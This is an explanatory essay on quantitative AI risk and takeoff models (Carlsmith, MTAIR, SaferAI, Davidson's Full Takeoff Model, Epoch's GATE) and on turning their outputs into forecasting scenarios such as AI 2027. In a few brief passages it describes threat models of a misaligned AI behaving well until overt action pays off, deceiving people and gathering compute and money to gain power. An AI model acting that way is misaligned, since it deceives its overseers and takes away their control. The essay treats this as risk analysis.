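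Human summaries can also contain errors. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, Meyer says that Carlsmith gives an 80 percent probability of transformative AI this century. Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be affordable to build by 2070, and he gives it a 65 percent probability. Anyone who takes a probability from an extracted network should check it against the original text.

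The structure may be worth more than the numbers. Meyer's *Bucknall Case Study* turns a paper on near-term AI into a network in which the danger arises through relations between states, corporate power and political decisions, none of which a growth model contains. But the original paper gave few probabilities, so the people extracting them had to guess what numbers to assign to phrases like "may intensify".

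SaferAI has tried to tie such models more closely to evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the harm that attackers would do without AI. They then ask experts how much a given score on an AI benchmark would change each part of the estimate. Their main application is cybercrime, where the yearly harm is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

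In an example with invented numbers, if 50 groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, the total damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $400 million. The real models use a range for each factor, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network. The result is a probability that yearly damage will exceed a given amount, which people can later compare with actual losses.

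Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. It isn't meant for harms that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most work on catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative, with few ways to give scenarios probabilities or compare them. They also warn that large Bayesian networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

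### From the map to a plot

These models give writers ways the world might respond to a disaster, as well as the disasters themselves. Carlsmith gives reasons why the world might recover after a trillion-dollar accident, including recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps a ban. High-profile accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in America, for example. He also explains how recovery could fail, and each failure gives a character a decision to make and a motive for getting it wrong. Careful developers might lose out to careless ones, or a dangerous system might behave well for years until overt action was worth the risk.

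The dependencies on MTAIR's map also rule out some easy plots. If AI improves very quickly in a story, governments can't also have ten years to learn from a series of small accidents.

The models are much less helpful with time and quantity. Carlsmith's only deadline is 2070, so the first serious accident could come in 2031 or 2068. He lists computing power, money and automated factories among the things a misaligned system might use to gain power, but doesn't estimate how many chips it could rent, what they would cost or how much of the economy would run without people. MTAIR has nodes for hardware and takeoff speed, but no yearly figures for prices or output. Running a takeoff model could supply some of these numbers, and modellers have since tried to combine the two kinds of model. A writer can tell from the map alone that society must come to depend on AI before people lose the ability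 to switch it off, but not how many years that would take.

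## 2023: the Full Takeoff Model and its simulated futures

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model covers the years that his and Cotra's earlier reports left out. He summarised the results in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI wrote the code and used *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* to announce a website where visitors can adjust the parameters and see how the simulated future changes.

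Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or in their head, so diagnosing a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year by making this a priority, and if there were enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

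The starting point of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought AI might reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and that at 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so 20 percent of their work was worth roughly $10 trillion.

### Once round the loop

The simulation advances in short steps. Each step begins with the effective compute in the largest training run:

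$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on the run}$$

"Software" is the efficiency of training algorithms compared with those of 2020. The size of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that a run equivalent to $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20 percent of tasks, and $10^{36}$ for all of them. He set the larger figure one order of magnitude above Cotra's median for transformative AI because he thought that AI able to do every cognitive task would be harder to build.

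From there the loop runs much as in GATE. AI systems take over tasks in the economy and in research, as long as there are enough chips to run them. The extra output, cheaper chips and better algorithms then allow a larger training run in the next step.

### The three production functions

Epoch AI's mathematical account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, centres the model on three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and the effective compute that runs AI systems, and depends on the level of automation and on productivity from other sources. Labour and this other productivity are exogenous. Without AI, they would make the world economy grow by about 3 percent a year.

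All three functions treat tasks as complements, as GATE's formula does. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$, the parameter that fixes how badly the tasks need one another, is −0.5. In a simplified version without capital, automating a share $x$ of tasks then multiplies output by an amount in this range:

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

The low end assumes that AI systems only match people on each automated task, and that the people they replace move to the other tasks. The high end assumes an unlimited number of AI systems. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

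In the full model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. If unlimited AI did all the cognitive work but nobody built more machines, output would rise only about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. Davidson called these limits a wild guess. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments has the same role as the machines.

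A further equation turns research into progress:

$$\text{efficiency} \propto R^{\,r}$$

$R$ is all the research effort to date, and $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when $R$ doubles. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates $r$ at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, or about 14 percent more for hardware and 74 percent more for software.

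Davidson based the hardware estimate on research spending and the price of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Returns had been higher before 2008, and the model lowers them further as chips approach physical limits. The software estimate is much less reliable. Davidson used the number of people publishing papers as a rough guide to research effort. Nobody had measured how quickly the computation needed for general AI was falling, so he followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency had doubled only every two and a half years.

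### When investors wake up

In the model, investment grows at about its existing pace until AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Governments and companies then "wake up" to what AI could do. Annual growth in hardware research rises from 4 to 17 percent, and annual growth in software research rises from 20 to 25 percent. World spending on computation for AI doubles about every three years, and the share spent on the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

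To choose these rates, Davidson looked at munitions production in the Second World War, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of American defence and space research after the war. He called the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Some of this spending takes effect much faster than the rest. A developer can use more of the world's chips without waiting for new factories. In Davidson's example, one company buys most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and trains a model with a hundred times the computation of any earlier run. If the remaining gap to full automation is small, that could close most of it. Extra spending on hardware research takes longer to work, because progress depends on all the research ever done. Even if annual spending grows by 17 percent a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster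 than 10 percent a year.

The wake-up rule is one of the model's cruder parts. Davidson didn't model what investors stood to gain, and called his assumptions about investment "hacky". It is also hard to believe that everyone would wake up on the same date, though a single date gives a simulation a clear turning point.

### A gap of four orders of magnitude

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

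Davidson had several kinds of evidence about the size of the gap in effective compute, and they gave different estimates. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing 20 percent of tasks to performing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

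Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. By extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would go with about 110 extra points, enough to separate someone who could do very few jobs from someone who could do nearly any. An AI model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much computation to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But this comparison treats ability as a single scale, and AI's abilities are very uneven. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else. If AI automates the first fifth of tasks by exploiting such strengths, the rest could be far harder, as Davidson acknowledged.

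The way people organise work could also narrow the gap. Handing a fifth of a job to AI is awkward when one person does all of it and knows the background. Firms usually need years to rearrange the work, and a fast takeoff wouldn't give them that long. AI might then become useful for part of a job only shortly before it could do the whole job.

Given the size of the gap, the length of takeoff is a simple division:

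$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{gap in orders of magnitude}}{\text{orders of magnitude per year}}$$

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, growing by four takes four years. But AI also helps with the research that increases effective compute. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that research would go about 1.3 times as fast with 20 percent of its tasks automated, and 1.8 times as fast with 40 percent. The table continues the pattern with two invented values and, for simplicity, applies the same speedup to all growth in effective compute.

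| Research tasks automated at the start | Speed compared with no AI help | Time for the next order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.77 years |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.56 years |
| 60% | 3 | 0.33 years |
| 80% | 6 | 0.17 years |

The whole crossing now takes a little over 1.8 years instead of four, and the last order of magnitude takes two months. In simulations of the full model, help from AI shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

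### The results of 2023

Summaries of the model give different lengths for takeoff, because Davidson and Epoch AI made several calculations. The dates and durations below are best guesses or medians from 2023.

| Calculation | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simple division, no AI help | – | 8 years |
| Full model with best guesses, no AI help | – | 12 years |
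| Full model with best guesses | 2044 | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo in Davidson's summary | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Monte Carlo on the website | 2045 | 3.6 years |
| Monte Carlo with lower training requirements | 2033 | 1.7 years |

The simple division assumes an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year. The full model adds delays, such as the slow response of hardware research, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. Help from AI then shortens it to five years.

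The abstract of Davidson's summary gives a median of "just 3 years", which comes from the Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. Takeoff is shorter in the simulation than in the best-guess run for two reasons. The simulation excluded combinations of parameters that implied AI could already automate more than a small part of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. It also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI speeds up its own development sooner. The website's slightly different medians may reflect later changes, since Epoch AI was still developing the model.

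Takeoff lengths varied widely around the medians. In Davidson's simulation, a tenth of takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth lasted more than 12.5. These figures exclude runs that didn't reach full automation by 2100, which were more than a tenth of the total. Davidson's personal estimate, which allowed for what the model omitted, had the same median of three years but a wider range. He gave a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of under four months and another 10 percent to one of over 20 years.

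The most useful output for a scenario writer may be the pace of change in the decade before full automation. These are the median doubling times, in years, from the same simulation, along with the economic growth rate implied by the last one.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | Gross world product | Economic growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 3% |
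| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 170% |

Ten years before AI could do everything, the economy looks ordinary, and explosive growth begins only about two years before that point. These figures are separate medians, so no single run has to match them all. Davidson also warned that the growth rates were almost certainly too high, because the model assumes AI is deployed as soon as it is ready.

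He expected the next stage to be faster still. He thought that once AI could do all cognitive work, superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically every cognitive task) would probably follow within a year unless people chose to slow down. By then developers could run enough AI systems to multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold.

### What moves the result most

Davidson tested which assumptions mattered by moving each parameter from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The computation needed to train AI that can do everything had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the FLOP gap. The penalty for research in parallel, which means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, ranked third, and the returns to software research ranked fourth.

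The training requirement matters so much partly because it limits the gap. If full automation needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest run so far, the gap must be smaller than three orders of magnitude. With a low requirement, takeoff also starts while the largest run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips, so developers have plenty of room to expand quickly. When Epoch AI lowered the median requirement from about $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP, the median date of full automation became almost ten years earlier.

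A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but it also brings full automation forward. Suppose that full automation always needs $10^{36}$ FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at $10^{32}$ FLOP. With a gap of six, it can do them at $10^{30}$, which is years earlier, so it starts helping with research sooner. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years by narrowing the gap delayed full automation by about three. A writer therefore can't assume that the slowest takeoff and the latest date from different runs belong together.

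Allowing for extra thinking time also brought full automation about five years closer on Davidson's best guesses. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could afford a run of $10^{36}$ FLOP, there would be enough chips to let smaller models think for very long periods.

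### Capability and use

Davidson's three-year median describes what AI could do, and he expected the world to change more slowly. If AI did as people intended, he thought its actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent. Firms adopt new technology slowly, workers and organisations that stand to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. The model leaves out these delays, as well as the supply of training data and whether AI tries to deceive or disempower people.

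The history of games is another reason to doubt such a short takeoff. AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess and Go, so it seems odd that it would cross the human range in most jobs within a few years. Davidson replied that investment in game-playing programs had grown more slowly and that AI hadn't helped to develop them. He also said the relevant range was narrower, because only very good players get paid. In Go, he estimated that getting from just below professional standard to the best in the world took only about 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more training computation. This is a good answer for a single game, but it is little help in estimating how much harder some jobs are than others, which the FLOP gap has to capture.

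### Newer data, earlier dates

Computing power and algorithms soon advanced faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the later check on Cotra's forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. Davidson's simple division had assumed half that rate, and only after investors recognized AI's potential. At the observed rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take just under four years, even without help from AI.

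*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, gives the Full Takeoff Model's original prediction, with Davidson's settings, as 2040. Runs with the newer data on computing power and algorithms have medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The dates in the 2040s therefore reflect what the model implied in 2023, and a scenario that uses them today needs a reason for progress to slow.

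The newer dates still depend on Davidson's two most influential guesses, the training requirement and the gap, because faster growth in effective compute doesn't show how much of it full automation requires. GATE still bases the training requirement on the human brain, as Davidson did. The AI Futures Project's own model instead extrapolates from AI systems' performance on programming tasks.

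## From 2023: turning model variables into events in a story

Since the Full Takeoff Model, writers have been able to get yearly figures for computing power, automation, the speed of AI research and world output from a single run. To build a scene from one of these figures, a writer translates it into something a character could see or pay for, then invents the remaining details. The translation follows from the run once the writer accepts a further assumption, such as the price of a chip. The invented details don't follow from the run, but they can still contradict it.

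### Effective compute

A sixteenfold rise in effective compute could come from sixteen times as many chips, which would bring building sites, power lines and local opposition. It could also come from algorithms that are sixteen times as efficient, in which case the only visible event may be a research meeting that went well. Models usually calculate the two parts separately, so a writer can base a datacentre on the physical part alone.

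To turn FLOP into money, the writer needs a chip's speed and price. Epoch AI bases GATE's default on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second and costs about $40,000. Agent-1, a fictional model in *AI 2027*, takes $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4. Suppose that training lasts four months, or about $10^7$ seconds, and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed:

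$$\frac{4 \times 10^{27}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 10^{7}} = 10^6 \text{ chips}$$

A million chips cost $40 billion. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 1.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor supplies. These totals depend on how long training lasts, and a company willing to train for eight months would need only half the chips.

Compute can also be converted into a number of workers. Astral Codex Ten quotes an example in which a developer trains human-level AI with $10^{32}$ FLOP (at 2020 efficiency) over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run it. If each copy needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, the developer has 100 million AI researchers. This number depends heavily on how much computation each worker needs. By default, GATE assumes that matching one human worker takes at least $10^{15}$ FLOP a year on the easiest task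 and $10^{24}$ on the hardest. The $10^{28}$ FLOP a year that it assumes were available for running AI in 2025 would be enough for up to ten trillion workers on the easiest task or ten thousand on the hardest.

### Share of tasks automated

A writer dramatising "30 percent of tasks" will naturally name some occupations, and must also choose their order, for example by having translators lose their jobs in 2028 and accountants in 2030. GATE places tasks on a line from 0 to 1, in order of the compute needed to automate them, but its documentation states that the model does not specify which real tasks come first. The model also does not distinguish manual from cognitive work, or routine from non-routine work, and no new tasks appear as AI spreads.

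The same share of automated tasks can affect jobs in different ways. If AI automates 30 percent of tasks, three occupations in ten could disappear, or everyone could hand over three tenths of their week. Davidson weighted tasks by wages, so in his model the work of a lawyer who earns four times as much as a call-centre worker counts four times as much.

A GATE run restricts what can happen to people whose work AI takes over. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do. A novelist who adds a hundred million long-term unemployed to such a run contradicts it, because the growth figures depend on those people working. Users can instead tie every worker to one task for life. That setting suits a story about mass unemployment better, but it tightens the bottlenecks and slows growth. Epoch AI considers both settings unrealistic extremes.

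If a model has no adoption delay, the writer also has to assume one, because firms may not yet have automated the tasks that AI "could readily automate". Suppose that AI can do 10 percent of tasks in 2027 and 30 percent in 2029. If firms take two years to adopt it, they have automated only 10 percent by 2029, and a character who works in an ordinary office may have noticed little change.

### AI R&D uplift

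AI R&D uplift is easy to turn into a scene because it describes people at work, but it is also easy to get wrong. An uplift of 2 means that research that would take a year without AI takes six months with it. That is a much stronger claim than a doubling of programming speed. If a researcher programs for half of a 40-hour week and AI doubles the speed of that half, the week's work takes 30 hours, an uplift of only 1.33. Waiting for chips to run experiments lowers the uplift further. In a survey at the AI company Anthropic, the median answer was a twofold coding speedup. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats that survey as evidence of a much smaller uplift for AI research as a whole.

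Even the present value is in dispute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, the average answer was four times as fast, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was twice as fast. A programmer would finish a week's work on Friday morning at 1.2 times the usual speed and on Tuesday morning at four times.

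A writer who applies uplift to a research team therefore needs to know how much of the team's week is spent programming and how long its experiments run. The writer has to invent the team's discoveries entirely.

### Output growth

To turn growth in gross world product into a household's experience, a writer has to decide what the extra output consists of and who gets it. Suppose the world produces 100 units and consumes 75. The next year output grows by 12 percent, but the share consumed falls to 70 percent because more money goes into chips and factories. Consumption then rises by 4.5 percent, to 78.4. Most families would have a good year, and construction firms would be extremely busy.

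GATE calculates the split between consumption and investment, so a writer can take that split directly from the run. But it has only one representative household, so the run contains no inequality. A writer who describes the gains going to chip owners in three cities, and a populist party winning an election because of it, has invented both the distribution and the election.

### One row worked through

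This example adds an AI R&D uplift of 2 to the 2029 row of the invented run in the first table. Effective compute is 64 times its 2027 level, because physical computing power has grown 16-fold and algorithmic efficiency fourfold. AI can do 30 percent of tasks, up from 10, and the world economy is growing by 5 percent a year, up from 3.

The translations in the outline assume that the largest training run used $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2027 and has grown in step with physical computing power since then. They also assume that chips are now four times as fast as the H100 at the same price, and that each one draws 2 kilowatts. Chips still reach 40 percent of their top speed, training still takes four months, and firms adopt AI two years after it becomes capable.

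| Event in 2029 | Kind | Further assumption, or what the run lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power reaches 16 times its 2027 level | Output | – |
| The largest training run occupies 4 million chips for four months | Translation | Size of the 2027 run, chip speed, length of training |
| The chips cost $160 billion and need 8 gigawatts | Translation | Price and power use of a chip |
| The developer builds beside a gas field in Alberta, and local farmers sue | Invention | Places, companies, courts |
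| AI becomes able to do 30 percent of tasks | Output | – |
| Handling insurance claims is one of the tasks already automated | Invention | The order of automation |
| Firms have handed over 10 percent of tasks | Translation | A two-year lag |
| An insurer in Leeds closes its claims department, and the staff occupy the building | Invention | Employers, unions, tempers |
| A research team completes a year's work in six months | Translation | The team gets the average uplift |
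| The team's leader stops checking the results before approving the next experiment | Invention | Habits and motives |
| The world economy grows by 5 percent | Output | – |
| A finance minister claims the credit | Invention | Politicians |

The writer could move the datacentre to Texas without changing any of the numbers. A different chip price would change the $160 billion but not the other figures. Changing the 30 percent would require running the model again.

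The outline also contradicts itself. If the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is capable, the 5 percent growth rate depends on firms having automated 30 percent of tasks. In the insurer's world, they have automated only 10 percent. Growth should therefore be closer to the 3 percent of 2027, and the datacentre should be smaller too, because a poorer world would probably buy fewer chips. The proper fix is to add the lag in adoption to the model and run it again. A writer who can't do that should at least lower the growth rate.

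### Deciding what to invent

In an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said the team did much of its computing forecast early and copied the numbers more or less directly into the story. The team could adjust those numbers later without disturbing the plot. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, such as the time between automating programming and automating all AI research. But changing the speed or date of takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly left those alone and used the forecast mainly to explain the reasoning behind them.

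Lifland described a trade-off between likelihood and detail, where detail gives readers something specific to dispute. The team wrote what it thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get, then filled in details it knew were improbable. For example, the story had to give its AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalled giving the one the team chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

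Choosing the likeliest event at every step creates a different problem. If some very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the likeliest course for any given month is that it doesn't happen. A writer who follows this rule for three years leaves it out entirely, although the chance of its happening at least once is about 67 percent:

$$1 - 0.97^{36} \approx 0.67$$

With five such independent events, a three-year story should contain three or four surprises on average, but this method produces none. The resulting story is implausibly calm as a whole, even though each month in it is plausible. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events and that the team perhaps should have sampled more of them. He also recognized that critics can point to any one of these events and correctly say that it is very unlikely to happen. A writer could draw the surprises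 at random from a list, much as a Monte Carlo simulation draws parameters, and tell readers they were chosen this way.

### Checking the story against events

The detail lets people check the scenario later. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, estimating how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the scenario. Overall, the quantitative measures progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most qualitative predictions were on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment, added in July that newer data suggested about 75 percent.

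The average combines very uneven results. In the story, AI systems scored 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72 percent. The best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as the story had it. Computing power mostly grew at the predicted pace, except perhaps for the largest training run, whose size outsiders could only guess.

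The headline number also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, while averaging over categories gives 58 to 66 percent. The AI Futures Project preferred categories because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns what AI can do with a given amount of compute. That is sensible, but averaging over individual predictions would have made the story look noticeably better.

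Two of *AI 2027*'s qualitative descriptions fit 2025 well: companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them, and specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies. It put the leader three to nine months ahead, but the real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. Its claim that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 is harder to judge, because in July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting.

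These grades warrant some caution because the team was marking its own work. It also admitted that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the story came out. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was even more favorable. It put reality only about a month behind the story's mid-2025 predictions, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raised the larger problem that, while anyone can look up a benchmark score or a company's revenue, people can at most discover that a model was not aligned and cannot confirm that it is.

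It can be hard to judge whether even a seemingly clear-cut event has happened. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explained that she had later decided the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. A writer who wants a checkable scene should decide in advance what would count as it happening.

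The story's political predictions have held up less well than its technical ones. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by August 2026 the early-2026 chapter on automated programming had held up very well, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China "wakes up", had not. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring chips a national priority. The same update put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. This estimate dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions, so it isn't directly comparable with February's 65 percent.

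AI R&D uplift had been one of the story's weakest predictions. In February, actual uplift was well behind the story, mainly because the team had concluded that its figure for early 2025 was too high. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. They based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't yet check the figure.

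## March 2025: Epoch AI's GATE model of compute, automation and growth

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. GATE calculates spending on AI, whereas the Full Takeoff Model has the user set the growth rates of that spending, which Davidson had to guess. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics that links a technical process to the economy. Its three modules, for compute, automation and production, cover the loop from investment to AI and back.

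### Compute

Money can raise effective compute by buying chips, improving their design or improving the algorithms that run on them. The technical paper for *GATE* combines these in one equation:

$$\text{yearly change in } C = g_S\,C - \delta\,C + I_Q\,H\,S$$

$C$ is effective compute, $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $g_S$ is its growth rate. $I_Q$ is the value of newly installed chips at normal prices, and $H$ is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. $\delta$ is the share of chips that wear out each year, 30 percent by default. $g_S$ multiplies the whole of $C$ because a better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, whereas a better chip design only improves chips bought later.

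Buying chips in a hurry is expensive because factories take about two years to build. With GATE's default settings, doubling the world's computing power in a year raises the average price of the added chips to ten times normal, and quadrupling it raises the average to a hundred times normal. GATE also limits the heat from all chips to less than 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates, which would still allow about a hundred times today's total energy use.

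For research, GATE uses Jones's equation with a ceiling added:

$$g_S = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I_S^{\lambda} \times \frac{\log S_{\max} - \log S}{\log S_{\max} - \log S_0}$$

$I_S$ is spending on research into algorithms, and $S_0$ is the efficiency of algorithms in 2025. The fraction at the end starts at one and falls to zero as efficiency approaches its maximum, $S_{\max}$, which is 10,000 times the 2025 level by default. When algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, developers have used up half of the available orders of magnitude, and progress is half as fast as it would be without a maximum. Chip design follows the same equation, with room for five orders of magnitude of improvement.

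The default for $\lambda$ is only 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10 percent. Epoch AI considers the returns to research among the most important parameters, but its technical paper and documentation imply different values. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency slows further progress by about 20 percent in the paper, but by about 7 percent under the documentation's defaults. Both start with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which is slower than the yearly tripling John Crox later found.

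### Automation

Some of the effective compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. GATE treats all training as a single run that never ends. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is false, but the simplification makes little difference because training runs grow so quickly that the most recently added compute accounts for most of the total.

In GATE, using more compute to run an AI system can partly replace training. A system that uses 100 times more compute to run performs as well as one with ten times more training. This works up to 100,000 times more running compute, which is worth about 300 times more training. A task slightly beyond the largest training run is therefore possible but expensive. If it needs ten times more training than any system has had, running AI on it costs 100 times the eventual minimum, and the cost falls as training runs grow. A writer can use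 this to show a new ability that only rich customers can afford at first, and take the date when it becomes cheap from a run of the GATE model.

In GATE's default run, AI can do 10 percent of tasks in 2025. This share stays constant until compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute until it reaches 100 percent at $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. Epoch AI took the FLOP figure from Cotra's biological anchors.

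The threshold depends on the FLOP gap fraction, which is 55 percent by default. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $10^{25.7}$, so full automation is 10.8 orders of magnitude away. In the documentation's verbal definition, further automation takes up the last 55 percent of that distance:

$$36.5 - 0.55 \times 10.8 \approx 30.6$$

Automation therefore starts to rise at $10^{30.6}$ FLOP under this definition, but at $10^{29.8}$ under the formula printed beside it. The formula measures the 55 percent from the point where AI can do 20 percent of tasks. That share climbs from 10 to 100 percent, so at 20 percent it has covered a ninth of the climb. The 5.9 orders of magnitude in the calculation are then eight ninths of the total, which is 6.7.

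These thresholds include the benefit of maximum thinking time. Subtracting 2.5 orders of magnitude gives the training run that developers actually need.

| Where the 55 percent starts | Threshold | Training run needed | Increase since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where automation begins to rise | $10^{30.6}$ | $10^{28.1}$ | 230-fold |
| Where AI can do 20 percent of tasks | $10^{29.8}$ | $10^{27.3}$ | 40-fold |

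If the effective compute of training runs grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Crox's analysis, automation starts to rise in summer 2026 by the formula and in spring 2027 by the verbal definition. The nine-month gap is trivial compared with the uncertainty about full automation, for which Epoch AI's range is $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP, but it matters more to a writer who has to decide when the first layoffs happen.

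### Production

GATE converts computing power into "digital workers" by dividing the compute available for a task by the amount needed to match one person at it. $T_i$ is the number of people and digital workers doing task $i$. The model combines all tasks into effective labour, $T$:

$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The integral adds up a continuous range of tasks, whereas the simplified formula for $T$ had only two groups. By default, $\rho$ is −0.65 and the production function becomes $Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$, which excludes land and other fixed resources unless the user changes the setting.

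To see how strong the bottlenecks are, start with an economy that has one unit of human labour on every task and no AI. Then give it unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks. Because $\rho$ is negative, an unlimited amount of a task adds nothing to the sum, which leaves only the other 70 percent. If workers can't change tasks,

$$T = 0.7^{\,1/(-0.65)} \approx 1.7$$

If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ units of human labour, and $T$ rises to $1.43 \times 1.73 \approx 2.5$. With no additional buildings or machines, output would be 43 percent higher in the first case and 80 percent higher in the second.

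| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Effective labour if workers can't move | Effective labour if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 350 |

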